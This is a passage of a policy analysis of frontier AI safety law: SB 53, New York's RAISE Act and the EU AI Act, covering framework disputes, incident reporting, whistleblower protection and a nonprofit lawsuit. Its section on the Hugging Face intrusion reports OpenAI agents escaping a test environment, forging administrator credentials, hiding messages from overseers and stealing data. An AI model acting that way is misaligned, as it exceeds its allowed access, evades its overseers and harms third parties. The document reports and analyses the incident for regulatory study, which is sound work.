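The table's layout supports the Midas Project's reading. The safeguards column already includes conditions, such as "for external deployment" beside the safeguards against misuse, so OpenAI could have listed autonomy there if it had wanted it to be a condition. But the column's heading describes the safeguards as "risk-specific", which suggests that each one addresses a particular risk. The risk involving autonomy is the only one in that row that safeguards against misalignment clearly address.

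Another table in the same document makes OpenAI's position harder to defend. The table's entry on long-range autonomy requires a report on misalignment safeguards "if a model has High or Critical capabilities" in any category. Read literally, this covers every model with a high rating. OpenAI could answer that the entry is about models with long-range autonomy, and that the column is headed "potential response". Under the literal reading, a model rated high only in biology would also have needed a misalignment report, although the biology row doesn't mention misalignment.

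The Midas Project's reading is more natural, since people normally look for a duty's conditions beside the duty. Several outside experts thought the text was perfectly clear. Still, OpenAI's reading is plausible enough that a prosecutor couldn't count on winning.

OpenAI's reading also depends on a factual claim about the model's autonomy that it had no definitive way to test. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI assumed high cyber capability without definitive evidence, but seems not to have applied the same caution to autonomy.

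The state would also have to prove large-scale use inside OpenAI, because the clause concerns that use and the public release alone wouldn't establish a breach. A court might also have to decide whether OpenAI's explanation in the safety report clarified the rule or materially modified it. A material modification would have required a published justification. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith could protect OpenAI's claim that it had complied, but the exception doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework.

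The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing California's laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. The question came up again in July, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Nolan reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (2026). The models had reportedly operated on their own for days, so Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. Nolan mentioned no state action over the February dispute.

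Google had a similar dispute in February. It had promised in its framework to run new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". According to Model Republic, Google released an update to its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later said it had run additional ones.

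### Separate documents for the law

Companies can also keep their more demanding promises out of the document they publish to comply with the law. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Model Republic, the compliance document is much thinner and defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic had followed it but learn little about whether the company had kept its promises in the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy.

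OpenAI did something similar on May 28, 2026. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says it is both OpenAI's framework under California law and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. Its top level for cyber capability repeats the wording of the "critical" level in the Preparedness Framework almost exactly. But its section on safeguards says only that OpenAI won't deploy a model while the remaining risk is unacceptable, and leaves out the instruction to halt development. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond what the law required.

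A prosecutor could argue that both documents bind OpenAI, because the company says that together they describe its practices. OpenAI would probably answer that it had clearly said which one counts. The state might have more success with the ban on misleading statements, which covers claims about either document. If OpenAI claimed to be following the Preparedness Framework when it wasn't, the claim itself could be an offence.

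OpenAI's new document also covers harmful manipulation, a risk close to the one the company dropped in 2025, because the EU Code requires signatories to consider it. However, OpenAI describes its approach as "exploratory" and hasn't set risk levels for manipulation.

### Ways to stop last-minute weakening

Any remedy has to allow useful changes. Braithwaite thought quick revision was one of the main advantages of letting companies write their own rules, and Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 partly because AI changes too fast for fixed policies. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.1 by April 2 and version 3.4 by July 8. OpenAI extended its monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face incident. A law that froze every framework for a year would have kept both companies' old rules in place.

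Most of this conflict disappears if the law treats stricter and weaker rules differently. A developer could adopt a stricter rule at once but would have to give, say, 30 days' notice of a weaker one. This notice requirement would have forced Anthropic to delay Claude Opus 4 by about three weeks or release it under the older security standard. Notice would give researchers and journalists time to object, but the developer could ignore them.

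Requiring an agency to approve any weakening of a framework would be stronger, and closer to ratification. The workload looks manageable. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of that part of the EU Code said they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it. If each revised its framework five times a year, the agency would read 25 to 75 revisions a year. Deciding which revisions weakened a framework would be harder. Anthropic's version 3.0, for example, removed the pause but added provisions for outside review, and people could reasonably disagree about the overall effect. The agency could avoid that argument by reviewing each loosened threshold or safeguard separately. But companies would make fewer promises if withdrawing them were hard, so this remedy also needs a minimum standard.

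A narrower option is to freeze the rules for each model. The developer would have to follow the framework that was in force when it began testing that model, or a stricter later version, until after the release. This would stop a company from loosening a threshold once it had seen the results, and a prosecutor would know which version applied. A company that expected bad results could still amend the framework before testing began. The EU Code already requires a company to confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, but the Code's rules on updates don't prohibit changes during those two weeks.

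Courts could borrow a principle from contract law and interpret an ambiguous clause against whoever wrote it. In the Codex dispute, this would favour the Midas Project's reading. Courts are usually more careful when the state wants to impose a penalty, because people need fair warning of what the law prohibits. A company that wrote the rule has a weaker claim to that protection, though a prosecutor would still be taking a risk. Companies might also respond by promising safeguards only "where appropriate", which would leave a court no ambiguity to resolve. Readers of the EU Code are instead meant to interpret its commitments in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. That would favour caution when a company can't tell whether a model is autonomous, but the instruction doesn't apply directly to a company's own framework.

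Notice periods and freezes would sometimes keep a safeguard in place even though it had turned out to be useless or was blocking the research needed to replace it. A developer should then be able to ask an agency for permission to drop the safeguard quickly, but neither California nor New York has assigned an agency to handle such requests.

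## Incident reports as a way to detect breaches

California sends no inspectors to frontier developers to look for breaches, and ARI expects enforcement there to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to satisfy opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

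A duty to report incidents partly fills the gap, because it gives the enforcer a reason to start moving up the pyramid without an inspection. An incident doesn't prove a breach, since a developer can follow its framework and still be unlucky, but it shows the enforcer when to compare the company's conduct with its promises. Failing to report can also be an offence in itself. To prove it, the state has to show that a reportable event happened and that the company didn't report it, which is usually easier than proving what a company meant by "sufficiently minimize".

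### What companies must report

Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois all rely partly on incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty, and the Code of Practice adds reporting deadlines for companies that sign it.

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm | Closely follows California | "Serious incidents", such as a death or serious harm to health or property |
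| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" under the Act; two to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | The state's AI office, DIGIT | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
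| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests, but the state may share reports with other officials | Closely follows California | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty for silence | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's deadline is much longer than New York's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that SB 1047, the broader Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have allowed only 72 hours. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its penalty applies only to large ones. A company with annual revenue of $400 million that trains a frontier model must therefore report incidents, but faces no fine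 under the Act if it fails to do so.

The European definition is unsettled because its drafters wrote it for AI systems, finished products such as chatbots, while Article 55 applies to the models underneath. It covers malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A model that hacks a company and copies its data doesn't clearly fit. But the Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, so its drafters apparently thought such a breach could count.

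### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards and was running the models as agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

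| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| July 5 | OpenAI's security team responds to an outage that agents caused; its leaders don't know the significance of the earlier signs |
| July 8 | After repairs, agents regain access to the internet |
| July 10–12 | Agents find login details for Hugging Face and break into its servers |
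| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible |

The agents operated outside their limits for about 11 days before OpenAI began to stop them. They obtained some private data from Hugging Face, and by July 19 they had administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI said the events didn't affect its customers' data.

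Accounts differ on who noticed the hacking. In its first statement on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. In a letter sent on August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states said OpenAI was unaware of the hacking while it went on. According to the letter, which relies on press reports, OpenAI identified its own models only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI. OpenAI's later timeline makes the two accounts mostly compatible. OpenAI's staff found suspicious activity in their own network, but three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

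### Why California's definition didn't cover it

The state said that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported in September. Assuming that the models used enough computing power to count as frontier models, the four parts of the definition apply as follows:

1. **Access to model weights.** Someone must have accessed, altered or taken a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury must have resulted. Nobody was reported hurt, so this part fails whatever the agents reached inside OpenAI.
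2. **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The agents' conduct resembles two of the law's examples, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But nothing in the published accounts comes close to the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the law excludes falls in a company's share price.
3. **Loss of control.** OpenAI plainly lost control of the agents for a time. The law requires that this cause death or bodily injury.
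4. **Deception of the developer.** A model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

The fourth part is the only one that doesn't require harm, and the state's position on it is debatable. The agents forged administrator credentials and hid messages in places OpenAI had not meant them to use, which a court might call deceptive. They did this during an evaluation, but it was meant to measure their hacking ability, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control, which makes it harder to deny that the incident demonstrated increased risk.

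However, a court could decide that the models evaded technical limits without trying to deceive anyone. The law doesn't define "deceptive techniques", and OpenAI's first statement described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. A cautious developer would have reported the event anyway, since a report has few downsides once the facts are public.

Neither OpenAI nor any official appears to have publicly disputed the state's conclusion. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, criticised the choice of a narrower law over his original draft, but that is a complaint about the definition, not about how the state read it. California's Attorney General investigated and sued OpenAI on November 16, but *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) describes an allegation that the company misled the public about how unsafe its products are, which doesn't depend on whether OpenAI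 had to report the hack.

The gap was partly a legislative choice. According to the Assembly committee, one change made to address opposition limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. Under the same limit, nuclear law would not have required anyone to report the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom.

### The complaint from Brussels

Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company's blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

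The complaint doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the Act. OpenAI published its statement a day after connecting its models to Hugging Face. Even if the Code's five-day deadline applied, OpenAI could have published first and still sent its report on time on July 25. OpenAI might also have sent the AI Office a confidential report without Benifei hearing of it.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the event to the AI Office. The Act's duties apply to companies that put models on the EU market, and the model that did most of the hacking was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not an internal-only prototype, also took part and copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If data theft counts as a serious incident, the Commission could argue that this brought the event within Article 55. Even so, it couldn't enforce the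 reporting duty until August 2, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement.

### Summaries of risks from internal use

Most of what California requires developers to publish about a particular model is due only when they release it. The prototype behind the intrusion would never have been released. SB 53 covers such cases separately by requiring large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries are due every three months, unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule.

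Developers submit summaries of their internal risk assessments through the same portal as incident reports. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the process as confidential and also invites members of the public to report incidents there. According to the Assembly committee, an earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their internal risk assessments.

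These summaries could alert the state to a danger before anyone is hurt. But the company must summarise "any assessment", so what the state receives depends on which assessments the company carries out and how frankly it describes them. The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports but doesn't expressly require it to review the summaries.

It is also unclear whether the summaries would reach an enforcer. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. The provision that expressly allows officials to pass on incident reports and reports from employees doesn't mention the summaries, and the law limits access to them to staff with "a specific need to know". The Attorney General's lawyers might qualify. If they don't, the office that receives the summaries could learn of a clear breach of the developer's framework but have no power to punish it.

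### Companies that don't notice and companies that don't tell

A company can't report what it hasn't noticed. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, but the law doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as discovery. At OpenAI, one team saw warning signs in late May that the leaders handling the July 5 outage didn't understand. If the law had covered serious failures of containment, and the 15 days had started when that team saw the signs, a report would have been due by mid-June, more than three weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

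A reporting duty therefore works better alongside a duty to monitor. OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, but it suggests that the company could have known much sooner at a modest cost.

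Other companies may notice and prefer to stay silent. Let *c* be what it costs a developer when the regulator learns of an incident, including the investigation, delays and any penalty for the underlying breach. Let *p* be the chance that the regulator would find out anyway, and *F* the fine for not reporting. Reporting costs *c*, while silence costs *p* × (*c* + *F*) on average. A developer that only calculates will report when

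*p* > *c*/(*c* + *F*)

If an incident would cost the developer $20 million once it became known, and the fine for not reporting it is $1 million, reporting is cheaper than hiding it only if the chance of discovery is above 95%. With a fine of $20 million, that threshold falls to 50%. The calculation leaves out bad publicity, which could matter more than the fine. Discovery was almost certain in the Hugging Face case, because the victim was another company that had already called the FBI. An incident that stays inside the developer's own network is much easier to hide.

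The formula also suggests that it might make sense to keep reports confidential, since secrecy reduces *c*. Regulators can go further and waive penalties. American aviation regulators generally don't penalise pilots for accidental violations that they promptly report to a confidential system run by NASA, so pilots share information they would hide if they expected to be punished. But if a frontier AI regulator offered the same protection for breaches of a safety framework, it would give up some of the sanctions that the reports were meant to trigger. As a compromise, it could reduce the penalty for a company that reports a breach early and keep the full penalty for a company that hides one.

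A company may know about an event but decide that it doesn't qualify as a reportable incident. Developers are asked on California's form to explain why an incident is a critical safety incident, but they don't have to explain a decision that one isn't. A developer can interpret an ambiguous phrase such as "deceptive techniques" in the way that avoids a report, and the state may never learn about that choice. Article 55 is stronger on this point because it requires companies to track, document and report serious incidents. But a company may also leave an event out of those records if it doesn't consider it serious.

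Outsiders can correct some of these omissions. Hugging Face could have used California's public reporting route, although the Office of Emergency Services has to review only developers' reports and may ignore others. Employees can also report problems to the Attorney General, with some legal protection.

### Proposals to widen the duty

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Those safeguards could include a wider reporting duty, but wouldn't have to. Singer and colleagues wrote in November that California would need to ensure companies report enough information about serious incidents.

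Legislators could reuse wording from SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act. SB 1047 would have covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, through causes such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request or a critical failure of technical controls. The RAISE Act had a similar definition before the chapter amendment, and the Hugging Face intrusion would probably have met both. The original RAISE Act also started the 72-hour period when a developer learned facts that supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, so a company couldn't have gained time by delaying its conclusion.

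The main drawback of a wider definition is that it would produce more reports. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found a few other cases in which models had used exposed login details on outside services. If every developer also reported each failed attempt to leave a test environment, officials could miss the serious cases among the trivial ones. Singer and colleagues include sorting through incident information among the design choices California faces. The state could ask for a brief notice of every serious containment failure and require a full report only when the agents reached someone else's systems. It would still need staff who could tell from a brief notice that something was badly wrong, which OpenAI's own staff failed to do in May.

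### California's first annual summary

The Office of Emergency Services must produce its first annual report on critical safety incidents for the Legislature and the governor by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report should show roughly how many incidents the office has reviewed and perhaps what kinds they were.

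The office's report won't name the companies, because the law requires anonymous, combined figures. There are so few frontier developers that even a short description could identify one, so the office may have to keep the details vague. The report must also leave out the kinds of sensitive information that developers may redact from their frameworks, such as trade secrets. It doesn't include the summaries of internal risks, and the office doesn't have to say whether any incident involved a breach of a safety framework.

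If the office applies the threshold as the state did in September, the Hugging Face intrusion won't count either. A total of zero could then mean that no serious incidents happened, that companies failed to notice or report them, or that the most widely discussed AI incident of the year didn't meet the definition.

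## Whistleblowers, watchdog groups and private lawsuits

An enforcer that relies on a developer's own reports learns only what the developer noticed and chose to pass on. Employees and outside groups can supply some of the missing information, and can complain publicly when the enforcer knows about a breach and does nothing. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed tripartism, which would give outside groups a formal role in this work.

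### How a third party guards against capture

Under tripartism, a public interest group has access to all the regulator's information, takes part in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and can sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator. By 1992 most Australian states had moved towards this in workplace safety. An elected union representative could accompany the inspector, read the inspector's report, and take enforcement action if the inspector wrongly failed to.

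The aim is to prevent capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. This is hard because the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage capture. The study of 96 Australian agencies found that regulators were gentler when they dealt with few companies in a single industry, kept sending the same inspectors back, and recruited inspectors from that industry. Scholz's theory predicts this, since people who expect to meet again have a reason to cooperate. But they also have more opportunity to strike corrupt bargains. The usual precautions, rotating staff and limiting their discretion, make both cooperation and corruption less likely. An agency that supervises a handful of frontier developers, and hires from the small number of people who understand their models, would be unusually exposed to capture.

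Ayres and Braithwaite extended Scholz's game to show that a little sympathy from the regulator for the company can help. Let α be the weight the regulator gives to the company's interests, from 0 for none to 1 if it wants only what the company wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both fight. A side that exploits a cooperative opponent gets 5, and the opponent gets 0.

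- If the company complies, cooperating is worth 4 to the regulator and punishing it anyway is worth 5 × (1 − α). The regulator leaves the company alone once α is above 20%.
- If the company evades, punishing is worth 2 and overlooking the evasion is worth 5 × α. The regulator stops punishing once α is above 40%.

Between 20% and 40%, the regulator is fair to companies that comply and still punishes those that don't. Above 40%, companies can evade safely.

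A group with the power to sue makes that second result more expensive to buy. If lobbying the regulator past 40% costs $5 million, and winning over each of ten groups costs the same, the company has to spend $55 million. It wastes all of it if one group can't be won over. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that any company would be foolish enough to try to bribe Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner. They also wanted the third party's position to be contestable, so that a rival group could replace one that had become too lenient and members could vote out its leaders.

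### Captured, zealous and uninformed groups

Groups can act badly even when companies haven't won them over. A leader may use the position to start a political career. Ayres and Braithwaite worried more about zealous groups, which attack cooperative companies to attract members and donations. A 1991 study by Scholz of workplace safety in 34 American states partly supported this concern, since it found that enforcement was less effective where workers filed more complaints. But Ayres and Braithwaite pointed out that bad enforcement may have caused the complaints, and that filing a complaint is a very weak form of participation.

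Ayres and Braithwaite thought that exclusion makes groups zealous. A group that rarely gets a hearing takes whatever victory it can, even a symbolic one, because it may not get another chance. Lack of information makes this worse. A group that can't tell whether a company is complying will see attacking every time as its best option, and a company that expects to be attacked whatever it does has less reason to comply. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore thought that more power and information would make groups more reasonable. As evidence, they cited strong union federations in Australia and Sweden, which rarely gave up steady gains for a dramatic fight.

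That evidence may not carry over to AI. Union members lose their jobs if the employer closes, so they have a reason to bargain. Someone who believes advanced AI could kill everyone has no comparable stake in the developer's survival. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that some groups won't bargain at all, such as environmentalists for whom no economic benefit justifies the extinction of a species.

They also accepted that legal rights are of little use to a group without money or technical advice. In AI, the right to see everything the regulator sees creates a further security risk, because the files might contain ways to get around a model's safeguards or steal its weights. A law could limit access to people who have passed security checks, but then fewer groups could compete for the role.

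### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Employees have much of the information that outside groups lack. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

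SB 53 protects some employees who report a danger even if nobody has broken the law. New York relies on its general employment law, and the EU applies its 2019 whistleblower directive to the AI Act.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, general law | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Workers, contractors, shareholders, board members, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work |
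| What they can report | A violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk | A violation of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A breach of the AI Act |
| To whom | The Attorney General, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | A supervisor, or a public body, usually after trying to tell the employer | The company, national authorities or the AI Office; the public in limited cases |
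| What they can win | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees and sometimes punitive damages | Remedies under national law, with the employer having to justify its treatment of them |

California also requires large developers to provide a channel for anonymous internal reports. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation, and pass the reports to its officers and directors every quarter. The channel is a modest version of Braithwaite's compliance group. It gets bad news past middle managers, but California doesn't make it a crime for anyone in the company to keep quiet, as Braithwaite would have for the compliance director.

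The strongest criticism of the Californian rules is about who qualifies for protection. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Earlier drafts had covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks the law addresses. Supporters of the law can reply that California's general whistleblower statute already protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected violation of state or federal law. An engineer in any department who reports that a developer has broken its framework is therefore probably protected.

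The reply doesn't cover dangers that are still legal. Suppose an engineer who ran servers at OpenAI had wanted to warn the Attorney General in May 2026, when agents were getting online without permission but had not yet broken into Hugging Face. The engineer may have had no violation to report, and SB 53 would have offered no protection if the engineer's job didn't include managing safety risks. Even a member of the safety team would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the danger came from a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. The engineer would have had a better claim in New York, where the general whistleblower law covers dangers to public safety whatever the employee's job.

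That helps to explain why New York's frontier AI law has no whistleblower section of its own. An early draft of the RAISE Act would have protected employees and contractors who warned of serious harm, but the legislature removed those protections before passing the bill in June 2025, and the chapter amendment didn't restore them. By contrast, an act that Connecticut's governor signed on May 27, 2026 protects whistleblowers who work on frontier models, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

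In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. People can write anonymously in any official EU language, and officials can send them questions through the same encrypted channel. The EU Whistleblower Directive began protecting people who report breaches of the Act only on August 2, 2026, so for about eight months the tool offered secrecy without that legal protection.

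A more lasting problem is that European law can't easily stop a Californian employer from firing someone in San Francisco, although an engineer in Dublin can rely on the directive. SB 53 doesn't help, because its list of people to whom an employee may report leaves out foreign regulators. Many of the employees who know most about frontier models therefore depend on the anonymity of the AI Office's tool for protection, and in a small research team a detailed report may reveal who wrote it.

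### What watchdogs can see and whom they can petition

Outside groups have to work mainly from what developers publish. The Midas Project used such material to allege that OpenAI had skipped promised safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. But the allegation depended on how widely OpenAI was using the model internally and on evidence about the model's autonomy, and the group couldn't examine either. The Midas Project was in much the same position as the uninformed group in Ayres and Braithwaite's model.

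Anyone may write to California's Attorney General, but SB 53 gives them no right to an answer. The EU has more formal channels. Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to a national market surveillance authority, an agency that checks whether products are safe. However, the AI Office, rather than these authorities, supervises general-purpose models, and Article 89 gives only "downstream providers", companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, a right to complain to it. A company that sells a medical chatbot could therefore complain about the model inside it, but the same complaint from a watchdog group would not have the same legal status.

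Ayres and Braithwaite suggested that some businesses might serve as watchdogs. Car rental companies might defend the public's interest in well-made cars, and flour millers might know best when a regulator was letting wheat prices stay too high. Downstream providers similarly know the models they use well and suffer when those models fail. But a company whose product depends on one developer's model may hesitate to report that developer.

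The EU also has a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts selected by the Commission. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert has to give the facts and the panel's reasons. After informing the AI Board, the Commission can then demand information or evaluate the model. If the panel needs information from a developer for its own work, it can ask the Commission to obtain it.

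This gives the panel some of the information and expertise that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted a third party to have. A watchdog group that persuaded the panel's members could get a complaint to the AI Office with their authority behind it. But the Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, and the panel can't sue a developer if the Commission does nothing. The panel's position also isn't contestable in Ayres and Braithwaite's sense, because the Commission chooses its members.

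### The nonprofits' lawsuit against five developers

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The plaintiffs were the consumer organisation Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices.

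According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint calls five practices unlawful:

- using AI systems to improve themselves repeatedly
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

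Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the groups also say these practices create a public nuisance, meaning harm to the public's health or its enjoyment of property.

Much of their evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with the intrusion into Hugging Face and lists other incidents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who estimated a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning helps the plaintiffs because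 it suggests that compensation after a disaster would be worth little, which gives a court reason to act beforehand.

The groups want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had on the day of the complaint. The other would stop them from letting AI systems autonomously carry out or direct research into more capable AI.

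Before a court considers any of this, the groups must show that they have the right to sue. California's voters tightened the Unfair Competition Law in 2004, and a private plaintiff must now have lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging, so fear of a future catastrophe isn't enough. Dino (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* that the groups allege they had to redirect resources from planned work to deal with the threats from these systems.

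The allegation fits *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court held that a doctors' association could sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent time countering the insurer's policy. The court said such spending could count as a loss if the association would have incurred it even without the lawsuit. The precedent probably helps a group founded to warn about AI less than a group that had other work to do, since the first would have to explain what it gave up. EconoTimes mentions Irreplaceable in particular as having shifted its resources.

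Winning the orders would be harder than getting into court. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, considers the evidence of safety problems substantial but the case for this remedy much harder to make. He objects that the complaint tends to treat incomplete understanding of AI systems as an inability to control them. A judge would have to decide what makes one system "more capable" than another, and supervise five companies' research. California courts sometimes refuse requests under this law that would require them to make complex economic policy. The orders would also leave every other developer free to continue.

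The suit doesn't appear to rely on SB 53. None of the five practices is a failure to publish a framework, follow one or report an incident. SB 53 may be more useful to the companies, who could argue that the legislature considered the dangers of frontier AI and chose to require disclosure instead of banning development. California's courts don't let plaintiffs use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that another statute clearly permits. But SB 53 doesn't expressly permit anyone to develop dangerous models, so the argument might fail.

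A narrower suit could try to enforce SB 53 directly. The Unfair Competition Law lets private plaintiffs treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice, sometimes even when that statute gives them no right to sue. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed customers to do this with a federal banking law, although Congress had repealed the section that let customers sue under it. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, but an order that a developer follow its own framework isn't a penalty, so a watchdog could ask for one. The developer would argue that the legislature meant to leave all enforcement to the state. The watchdog would again have to show a loss of money or property, and the framework would have to be precise enough for a judge to enforce.

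Such an order would be a middle step on the enforcement pyramid, whereas the November suit goes almost straight to the top. That choice fits Ayres and Braithwaite's account of excluded groups, which have little reason to ask for less because they have no ongoing negotiation to protect. It could also reflect a sincere belief that nothing milder would prevent a catastrophe, in which case including the plaintiffs in negotiations wouldn't have changed their demand.

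Not all private lawsuits encourage caution. Bot Mutiny mentions another suit, reported by CBS News, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. If courts accepted both sets of claims, developers could face liability for continuing development and for agreeing with one another to stop.

### The parts of tripartism that are missing

Outside groups get some of the information that tripartism would give them, but no jurisdiction gives them everything the regulator has. California's incident reports and the full frameworks that the AI Office receives do not have to be public.

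No frontier AI law gives watchdog groups a role in negotiations between an enforcer and a developer. Civil society groups helped to draft the EU's Code of Practice, but Ayres and Braithwaite designed tripartism for enforcing rules that already exist. If California's Attorney General settled a case against a developer for not following its own framework, SB 53 wouldn't require the state to consult anyone. Under American antitrust law, the public normally has 60 days to comment on a settlement between the government and a company before a judge approves it, and the government must respond. A similar rule for AI settlements would let groups object to a weak deal without giving them a veto.

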